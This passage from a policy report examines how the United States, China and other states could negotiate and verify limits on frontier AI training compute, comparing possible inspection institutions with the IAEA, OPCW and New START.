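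Nuclear fuel is a useful comparison. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so governments had to let inspectors in. They could accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. By the late 1970s, satellites also had both military and commercial uses, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. American officials thought a ban on anti-satellite weapons would require inspections that revealed too much.

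A ban on military AI would face the same problem as the ban on anti-satellite weapons. A limit on computing is somewhat easier to verify. If no one may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, inspectors don't need to know whether the model is for an army or a chatbot company. But they do need to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips, such as answering users' questions. The data center may also contain valuable models, customers' data and government work that the owner wants to keep secret.

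A limit on the number of chips at each site would need less access. Outsiders can estimate a large site's capacity from satellite images, but the upper estimate for Horinger is about four times the lower one. Estimates this rough are good enough to notice a huge new data centre but not to enforce an exact quota. A chip count alone also would not show whether a site as large as Horinger was complying with the 10^26 limit.

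The risk to secrets also differs between the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites, than for one whose government hides much of what it does. This suggests that China would find inspections harder to accept. But American companies have more commercial secrets to lose and can lobby against inspections. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the US pharmaceutical industry opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. He suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters, check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, and rely on remote monitoring for the rest.

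Vaynman and Volpe would make military AI recognisable rather than try to control AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would do this through, for example, distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts. The cartel could make later arms-control deals on military AI easier, but it would not limit the size of training runs or prevent a commercial developer from building something uncontrollable.

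### Who has to join

Any worldwide limit on the largest models has to include the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. Scher and colleagues would start with these two. They think it could take decades before developers can build superintelligence safely, and their draft agreement aims to prevent it until then. The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. Scher and colleagues want few states on the council, so that it can change the rules quickly, but as many countries as possible in the agreement.

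The chip-making economies of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could also undermine a limit by supplying chips to countries outside it. Taiwan is the most awkward case, because China claims it as a province and would object to signing a treaty with it as a state. Taiwan could instead apply matching rules through its own law, or join under another name, as it did at the WTO, where it is a member alongside China as a "separate customs territory".

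The lower the limit on training runs, the more countries need to join the agreement. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. At the H100's release price, these chips would cost about $1 billion, which few companies outside the United States and China could spend on a single cluster. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for any above 10^22. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about 290 H100s over the same period, at a cost of about $10 million. A mid-sized company in almost any country could afford that, so nearly every country would have to join for a limit this low.

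They chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model requires, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times their limit. They think an agreement between the United States and China would hold back the next developer for only a couple of years unless it was enforced in other countries. They would offer reluctant governments security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, impose sanctions on holdouts, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

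### Four ways to negotiate

The governments could bring these countries together in several ways.

| Format | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | The United States and China negotiate alone | China may not accept a limit that leaves US allies free |
| Two-step | The United States and its allies informally agree on a position, then negotiate with China | The allies have to hold to a common position |
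| Double treaty | The allies conclude a treaty, then negotiate a second one with China | The first treaty takes time, and China may resent its terms |
| Led by other countries | Other governments write an agreement and invite the two powers to join | Neither power has to accept |

The two-step format looks the most workable. Britain and other American allies could develop advanced AI themselves, so China has good reason to want them covered. An informal understanding is also quicker than a treaty, as the one with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment showed. But limiting their own AI companies would be a much greater sacrifice for the allies than limiting equipment sales was. If the allies could not agree, bilateral talks would be better.

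An agreement led by other countries might help establish standards, but it is a poor way to limit the two leaders, the United States and China. They could negotiate a limit themselves if they wanted one, and other countries would have little to pressure them with if they didn't.

Belfield would start with the suppliers instead. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless it met safeguards set by an International AI Agency. This follows the export rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). At first, only the few governments that control the supply chain would have to take part actively.

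The suppliers would build the agreement in stages. They would first give each chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies. Next they would establish a chain of custody, making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and audit sellers at random. Chips made later would carry security features such as location verification. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the safeguards system only in the final stage.

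Belfield thinks China would probably stay out of the agency, at least initially, because it is hostile to the export controls and the West fears espionage. But he argues that his proposal would be less antagonistic than the existing controls, because a country could regain access to chips by accepting the safeguards.

That offer has become less persuasive since 2024, when Belfield wrote that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small and Chinese self-sufficiency years or decades away. Smuggling has turned out to be large, and China has been refusing American chips that Washington approved. Access to chips could still persuade countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to accept inspections, but it probably would not be enough to persuade China.

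### Does it have to be a treaty?

The United States can ratify a formal treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting consent. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, when only 48 senators voted for it. It approved the New START nuclear treaty in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, after President Obama promised more than $85 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. A president might have to make similar concessions to get an AI treaty approved, perhaps by promising more money for military AI that stayed within the limit.

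An executive agreement avoids the two-thirds Senate vote, but US arms control law bars the president from agreeing to limit "armaments" in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with authorisation from Congress. Nobody has settled whether AI chips count as armaments. Congress can authorise an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first US-Soviet agreement limiting nuclear missiles.

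Congress would probably have to act in any case, because the government would need legal authority to stop American companies from training large models and to let foreign inspectors into private data centres. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress still had to pass a law the following year to allow inspections of chemical plants.

A purely political commitment would be the quickest option. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form, and President Trump left it in 2018 without needing a vote. That precedent would worry China, which would be giving inspectors access in return for a commitment the next president could abandon. Senate consent makes a commitment more credible, although a president can withdraw from treaties too.

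Some proposals would be hard to achieve without a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models and companies and have the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Congress is unlikely to let a president give an international body that power over American companies by executive agreement. A deal in which each government enforced a fixed limit on its own companies could start more informally and become a treaty later.

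### The case for racing

Some people think an agreement is more dangerous than a race. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period and help everyone see the risks more clearly.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same collection that competition makes companies and governments neglect safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument is weak where it combines speed with transparency, because states in a close race have strong reasons to hide their progress. An agreement with inspections would reduce uncertainty more than a race would.

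Another argument for racing is that the United States is winning. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. In the two-state example, suppose A is ahead and expects 2 rather than 1 from an open race. The deal then gains A only one point, and the threat of returning to a race deters it less. Inspectors would have to catch half of A's cheating instead of a third. A leader therefore has less reason to agree and needs closer monitoring if it does.

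How much this matters depends on how secure the lead is. The United States has far more computing power than China, but a six-month lead in models could disappear during a long pause or through theft. There is also a tension in the case for winning, because if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it succeeded.

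### Sabotage in place of a deal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a proposal on that danger, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each state would deter its rivals from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes possible attacks ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. A state could make such threats without its rival's consent or a treaty.

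Suppose that, in the two-state example, sabotage destroys A's lead and returns both states to an ordinary race. The rival has to detect the project and then attack it successfully. If each step succeeds half the time, sabotage works one time in four. Racing alone is then worth 3.25 to A on average, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the threat of sabotage would not be enough to deter A. This calculation leaves out the risk that the attack starts a war.

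Detecting a rival's project is the harder part. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. A state might miss a rival's project and so fail to stop it, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a threat and bomb it. Other critics say that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its project, because it would lose about as much by halting as by being sabotaged.

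*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that rivals will be tempted to attack whether or not anyone adopts its strategy. The strategy would make threats of attack more predictable by tying them to specific activities, above all fully autonomous AI research, and by starting with minor disruption. Even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on defending its data centres, which would slow it down.

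They also accept that the simplest version needs no treaty but that more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They think rivals are unlikely to volunteer for inspections without a strong reason, but that fear of sabotage could be one. Deterrence is therefore more a possible route to an agreement than a replacement for one. A state that wants to avoid a mistaken attack has to show its rival what it is doing, which again means letting someone inspect its data centres.

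Others would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's AI without rushing to match it. In the example, resilience would raise the payoff of 0 for the state that falls behind, giving it less reason to race out of fear. The other state would still be tempted to race for the 4 points.

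### Entrenchment and surveillance

A limit might also make the present leaders' advantage permanent. The NPT divides its members into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else, and critics have long called this unfair. Belfield expects the same complaint about his proposal, especially from large chip importers. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would be openly selective, and Scher and colleagues' council would begin with only two governments.

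The draft by Scher and colleagues is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its limits on new training would also apply to the United States and China. But it would also preserve access to current AI, so American companies could keep selling models they had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, while a newcomer in India or Brazil could not train an equivalent. Sharing access to the existing models, as Belfield also recommends, would spread the benefits but leave the leaders in control. Countries like India and Brazil would have to decide whether protection from a dangerous race was worth depending on the leaders.

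The other worry is that governments would use the monitoring to watch their own citizens or companies. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course is riskier. Belfield would address this by monitoring very little. He estimates that only about one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips, so ordinary computers and small-scale computing would be exempt. He also describes remote checks that would let an auditor see whether a chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

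This is a reasonable answer for rules that cover only large clusters. But Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research, because better algorithms could make a fixed compute limit obsolete, and the answer doesn't work as well for those restrictions. To enforce them, governments would have to interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers to find out what research was being done, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

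## What institutions multilateral monitoring would need

If the United States and China both agreed to a limit of 10^26 FLOP, somebody would have to check that they kept to it. The inspectors would need legal authority, equipment and a body to report to. The record of nuclear and chemical arms control suggests that a working inspection system has eight parts:

1. an agreed definition of the controlled item
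2. baseline declarations, in which each party first lists what it already holds
3. a legal right of entry, including entry to sites that a party has not declared
4. an inspectorate with staff, a budget and laboratories
5. protection for trade and military secrets
6. a body that decides whether a party has broken the rules, and a voting rule for it
7. penalties
8. national laws that bind companies

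In December 2026, some governments have national versions of a few of these for AI computing. No international version of any of them exists.

### How rarely states accept inspectors

Many arms-control agreements don't provide for inspection. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, "verified compliance", an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. Under "demonstrated compliance", states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Under "consultation", parties can raise concerns but have no binding way to settle them. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, is at the lowest level, which has no oversight.

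Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They made two in the 2010s, including the US-Russian New START treaty, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues argue that verification requires rivals to trust each other while they are highly vulnerable to each other, and that these conditions ended with the optimism that followed the Soviet collapse.

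The counts are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. By 2000 governments had negotiated inspections for chemical weapons, nuclear tests and long-range missiles, so fewer obvious subjects remained. Counting new agreements also leaves out improvements to old ones, such as the "additional protocols" that give nuclear inspectors wider access, most of which came into force after 2000. Even so, governments have not set up a permanent international inspectorate since the one for chemical weapons began work in 1997, so few officials today have experience of building one.

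### Three inspection systems and how they failed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia inspected each other under New START.

| | IAEA | OPCW | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | 190 in 2024 | 193 | 2 |
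| Inspectors | International staff | About 100 international staff | Officials from the other side |
| Inspections | Over 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024 | 200 industry inspections in 2025 | Up to 18 a year by each side, but none after March 2020 |
| Yearly budget | About $550 million | €82.9 million in 2026 | No common budget |

The inspection figures come from the IAEA and from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW's budget comes from a decision by its members (OPCW, 2025). The IAEA total is inferred from Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), which puts the American and Chinese share at 45%, or roughly $250 million.

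Nuclear inspection starts with accounting. Each state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with each plant's records, measure and sample the material, and leave cameras and seals in place between visits.

Iraq exploited the system's dependence on what states declared. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing missing, while Iraq worked on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites and in other Tuwaitha buildings that they did not visit. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material. By June 2025, 191 states had inspection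 agreements but only 144 had additional protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

The OPCW verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants to check that they are not making new ones. Most of its industry visits are to ordinary factories. Only 11 of the 200 inspections in 2025 were at sites handling the chemicals in Schedule 1, the convention's most tightly controlled list.

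Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a stockpile that other countries helped to remove and destroy. The declaration was incomplete. Since 2014, OPCW inspectors have identified 26 issues in Syria's declarations, and 19 were still open in March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme. The government that hid them fell in December 2024, and its successor is cooperating, but inspectors had visited only 20 of the sites by March 2026.

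Evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive. In August 2025, Syrian experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors waited until the trip was safe, and when they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. A data-centre owner could move chips out of a building in much less time than the inspectors took to arrive.

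New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, with locations. Each could send inspectors at short notice to check a base against the list. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how monitoring under the New START treaty broke down. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022, and they never resumed. The United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023. The next month President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors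 to check.

The inspections ended because of a dispute about Ukraine. An agreement between the United States and China on AI computing could collapse the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, even if both countries were keeping to the limit.

### Agreeing on what to count

Nuclear inspectors measure material by weight. The IAEA's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need to make a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals and also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon.

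The Chemical Weapons Convention's broader ban covers substances that its negotiators never listed. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's director-general replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone makes it a chemical weapon. New START used simplified counting rules, such as counting each heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

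Governments have no shared definition of AI computing. The United States classifies chips by their total processing performance, while the EU counts the FLOP used in training. Proposals for international agreements set their lowest thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could reach the bottom of that range in about a month. Reaching the top would take about 2,900 H100s running at the same speed for 100 days. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to include post-training and the computing a model uses after release.

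The compute threshold largely determines how many sites need inspectors. If each of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips were as fast as an H100, there would be enough for at most about 700 sites capable of a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. That is about half the number of sites where the IAEA works. At a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the maximum would be about 70,000. The real numbers would be lower, since the biggest data centres hold far more chips than such runs need.

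An AI agreement would also have to update the thresholds that define what it covers often as algorithms improve. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals did not change between 1997 and 2019. Negotiators would therefore need to let a technical body adjust the thresholds within agreed bounds, without sending each change back to national legislatures.

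### The first inventory

Inspectors need a baseline declaration to compare later findings with. Thirteen states with little or no nuclear material still have old agreements with the IAEA that suspend the agency's right to inspect and do not require an initial report on all nuclear material. The IAEA reports that it can no longer draw any conclusion about whether these states are complying.

A baseline for AI chips would be easiest to compile in the United States, where a few companies own most of the hardware and the sellers have records. China would have to list the chips that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of these chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 45 clusters that could each complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. An inspector could not tell from the total alone whether China had left out some of the smuggled chips.

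Chinese companies would also be more likely to declare smuggled chips if doing so did not expose them or their suppliers to American penalties. An agreement might therefore need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date.

The declaration also carries a military risk, because a list of every large data centre could be used to choose targets. This matters if the two governments are already considering sabotage. Iran's case suggests that an attack could also stop inspections. Iran has not let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites since the United States and Israel attacked them in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2025), but by November 2026 it had been without access to the bombed sites for 17 months. In March 2026 it told member governments that it could not give assurances that the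 declared material remained in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026).

### Getting inspectors through the door

Routine inspections cover the places a state has declared. To find hidden activity, inspectors also need the right to enter other places. The EU (2026) calls the IAEA's additional protocols "indispensable" for assuring that a state has no undeclared nuclear material.

The Chemical Weapons Convention grants a stronger formal right to inspect. Any member that suspects another of violating it can request a challenge inspection, at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state cannot refuse. No member is known to have requested one since the convention entered into force in 1997. A government that requests one risks a diplomatic dispute, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

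The staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can't make an accusation on behalf of its member governments. In March 2026 the director-general called allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but said that the staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative", so the matter was for the member governments.

No agreement gives one state the right to inspect another's data centres. The closest equivalent is the checks that chip sellers' governments can require. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. They think the US export-control bureau, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce these within about a year, and that the same methods might later help monitor an international agreement. But a seller's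 export conditions do not cover Huawei's chips, and an auditor abroad still needs the host government's permission to enter a data centre.

Even with a strong right of entry, inspectors depend on the government in power to let them in. Iran's agreement with the IAEA does not allow it to suspend inspections under any circumstances, yet Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Treaty rights still make a refusal visible and give other governments grounds to respond.

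### Protecting secrets

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is so rare because inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with compliance. To limit this, New START let the host cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. At chemical plants, the host can shroud sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms and records the inspectors see.

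These rules have not always satisfied companies or governments. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues note that American worries about trade secrets blocked one proposal for verifying it.

Inspectorates also have to protect what they collect. Between its council meetings in October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign. An AI inspectorate would be a more attractive target if its files included details of data-centre security or unreleased models. It would be safer to collect as little as possible and leave the most sensitive records on the host's premises.

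Without special tools, an inspector can learn essentially nothing about what a computer is computing by standing next to it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. This protects the owner's secrets but makes an ordinary visit to a data centre nearly useless for checking a training limit. Privacy-preserving computation could help. Lawfare describes it as a way to prove that a program ran correctly on private data while showing the other side only the result. The two governments would have to trust the equipment as well as the mathematics.

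### Staff, money and laboratories

The IAEA has a laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria that analyses nuclear samples, and workshops for its cameras and measuring instruments. The OPCW sends samples to approved laboratories in member states and has its own technology centre. An AI inspectorate would need a comparable place to test monitoring devices, take chips apart to look for tampering and rehearse inspections on a real cluster. If the United States or China alone supplied the equipment, the other would suspect that it contained hidden weaknesses.

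The number of staff needed is hard to judge from the nuclear case. Pearls and Irritations reports that the IAEA has about 800 inspectors. But NEI Magazine reports that IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which would be only about 18 days each if there were 800 of them. The 800 probably include analysts and technicians who support the inspectors.

Skilled staff would cost more for AI inspections than for nuclear or chemical weapons inspections. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. A recent OPCW vacancy, *Inspector (P-3)*, offered about $8,700 a month, in the middle of that range. Senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million a year. Hiring a hundred of them at $500,000 each would cost $50 million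 a year, more than the OPCW's 2026 verification budget of €33.2 million.

The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. An AI inspectorate could set no such limit, or borrow engineers from companies for short periods. Borrowed engineers would bring current knowledge, but they might favour a former employer or bring a competitor's secrets back to their own company.

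These sums are small beside the cost of AI hardware. The OPCW's verification budget is about €160,000 per industry inspection planned for 2026, which overstates the cost of an inspection because the budget also pays for other work. At that price, visiting 700 data centres twice a year would cost about €220 million, while the chips in one cluster able to exceed the 10^26 limit in 100 days cost roughly $1 billion.

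Getting governments to pay on time is harder. The United States and China have both been late with their contributions to the IAEA, and in June 2026 its director-general warned that the agency might be unable to meet its legal obligations. The only penalty is that members lose their vote after two years of arrears. At the OPCW, 32 members were in arrears in November 2025. The organisation plans 210 industry inspections in 2026. Before the pandemic, it carried out 241 a year. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) calls for a return to 241 in 2027, the number provided for in the budget.

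The two largest contributors to an AI inspectorate's budget would also be the two states that most needed inspecting. Either could weaken the inspectorate by paying late, without openly breaking any rule on computing. A fee on new chips would reduce that risk. Charging $20 for each of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 would raise about $118 million, more than the annual budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

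### Deciding on breaches

Inspectors report what they find, and governments decide whether it is a breach. At the IAEA, a 35-member Board of Governors makes that decision. Thirteen members have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the others are elected for two years. The board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance. New START's joint commission worked by consensus, so Russia could block any finding against itself.

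The choice of voting rule can change the result. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board that September called the finding "long overdue". Under the OPCW's rule, the resolution would have failed, because a board of 35 would have needed 24 votes. Under New START's rule, Iran could have vetoed it.

Majority voting also helped the OPCW when the Security Council was deadlocked over Syria. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team identifying who had used chemical weapons there. The following year the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give that task to the organisation itself. Its work has been slow. The OPCW's investigators took until January 2026 to publish their conclusion that a helicopter under Syrian air force control had dropped a chemical cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

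A body governing AI chips would have to work much faster, because a prohibited training run might take only 100 days. It might have the power to order a temporary halt while it investigated, with more votes required for a final finding than for the halt.

Choosing the members would be harder still. Scher and colleagues would begin with a council of two, which could act only if both members agreed. Adding other governments would allow majority votes, but neither power is likely to accept a system in which the other's allies could outvote it. Independent experts could still publish their technical findings without a vote, even if a member vetoed punishment.

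Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their September summit (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two countries are now developing a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). In Wan and colleagues' terms, this is consultation at most, because the two governments have not agreed on a limit whose violation they could discuss.

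### What happens to a violator

The IAEA cannot impose sanctions. Its board can refer a state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a response.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ensured that no country, including Russia or China, could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. The United States told the IAEA's board in November that the sanctions applied under six earlier resolutions. Russia and China refuse to recognise the renewed sanctions, and Iran has still not readmitted inspectors to the bombed sites.

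Under an AI agreement, chip exports could stop automatically unless the inspectorate certified each year that the buyer was complying. This would put pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on China or the United States.

If either of those two countries broke the agreement, the main penalty would be that the other resumed racing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, covers how to detect a violation but not what response would deter one. Smaller penalties would be useful because governments will be tempted to ignore a false declaration if the only possible response is to end the agreement. Penalties could start with extra inspections, then suspend new data-centre construction, and end with withdrawal by the other side.

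In 2021 the OPCW's members imposed an intermediate penalty on Syria by suspending its right to vote and hold office. The penalty had little practical effect on the Syrian government, but the members could impose it without the Security Council.

### Binding the companies

Treaties bind governments, but companies own most large AI data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass laws that apply the treaty's rules to people and companies on its territory. Most members have a national authority that collects companies' declarations and escorts inspectors. New START hardly needed such laws because the two governments controlled the missiles and bases.

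National law can delay inspections even after a government ratifies a treaty. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but inspectors did not begin visiting its commercial chemical plants until 2000, because officials still had to write regulations after Congress passed the implementing law.

Several jurisdictions, including China, the EU and California, already have binding rules for AI (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). These rules give regulators a legal relationship with the companies that an agreement would have to cover. But *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers, points out that American, European and Chinese rules rely on developers' reports about themselves, which cannot replace outside checks. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*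 (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) finds the same weakness in rules based on training compute.

Self-reporting may satisfy a regulator that can fine a company or search its offices, but a foreign government can do neither, and it would also have to worry that the regulator was helping the company to cheat. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Each country's regulator could inspect all the covered data centres, with foreign inspectors repeating the checks at a random sample of them.

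### Designs for an AI inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues set out a fuller design in June 2026. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two sides inspect each other in 95% of cases and use international inspectors in about 5%. Multilateral treaties use international inspectors in about 47% of cases. International inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The sample contains only treaties that had verification, so it shows how governments have organised inspections but not whether they would accept them for AI.

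The design has three layers:

- **Continuous monitoring.** A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, along with records that companies volunteered.
- **On-site inspections.** Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites and would also respond to anomalies or to requests from member states.
- **Automatic challenges.** A sufficiently suspicious reading would trigger an inspection without any government having to accuse another.

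The organisation would deal with industry much as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does. Its monitoring would follow the model of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which has a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories for detecting nuclear explosions.

Triggering challenge inspections automatically would address the reluctance that has left the OPCW's unused, but states would then dispute what the trigger should be. Seismic stations can detect an underground explosion from another country, but electricity use does not reveal whether a data centre is training a model or answering users' questions. A sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many innocent sites, while a less sensitive one would be easier to evade by spreading the work over several buildings. The inspected states would also supply some of the data, so negotiators would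 have to make missing data a trigger too.

National governments would still do some of the monitoring. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, all ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance were in bilateral agreements. The researchers recommend including the same protection in a multilateral AI treaty. A government could then point out a suspicious building to the inspectorate even if the inspectorate had no satellites of its own.

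American and Chinese researchers have also started to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum in November, proposes first turning broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check. For example, "this company develops AI safely" is too vague to inspect, but "no training run at this site exceeded 10^26 FLOP" is specific enough. The paper's three approaches use oversight, technical proofs and monitoring through the computing infrastructure.

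Shih and colleagues treat the approaches as complementary. Combining them would help if one government distrusted a particular device or group of inspectors. They also recommend research on verification that both countries can trust, and this research could begin before the governments agree on a limit. Some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and Shih and colleagues say practical arrangements will need more testing and discussion with officials and companies. Their paper is evidence that experts in both countries can agree on a research agenda, but it does not commit either government to accepting inspectors.

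### What has to exist at each stage

The eight parts do not all have to be ready at once. Some belong in the text that governments sign, while others can follow.

| Deadline | What the parties need | Why it cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| Before signature | Definition and counting rules, rights of entry, protection of secrets, voting rule, penalties | Governments need to know what they are accepting |
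| Before entry into force | National laws, initial funding, a core staff, tested equipment | The obligations start on that date |
| Before the first inspection | Baseline declarations, trained inspectors, visas and immunities, procedures for each type of site | Inspectors need something to check and legal permission to check it |

Postponing items from the first row is possible but risky. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, before the IAEA had finished the model agreement for inspections under the treaty. Each state then had to conclude its own agreement with the agency, and as of June 2025 three states still had not brought one into force.

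The Chemical Weapons Convention settled much more in advance. Its annexes listed the chemicals and set out the inspection procedures, and after the signing in 1993 a preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors. New START moved quickly once it was in force because both governments already had inspectors from earlier treaties. They had 45 days to exchange their first full set of data, and inspections could begin after 60 days.

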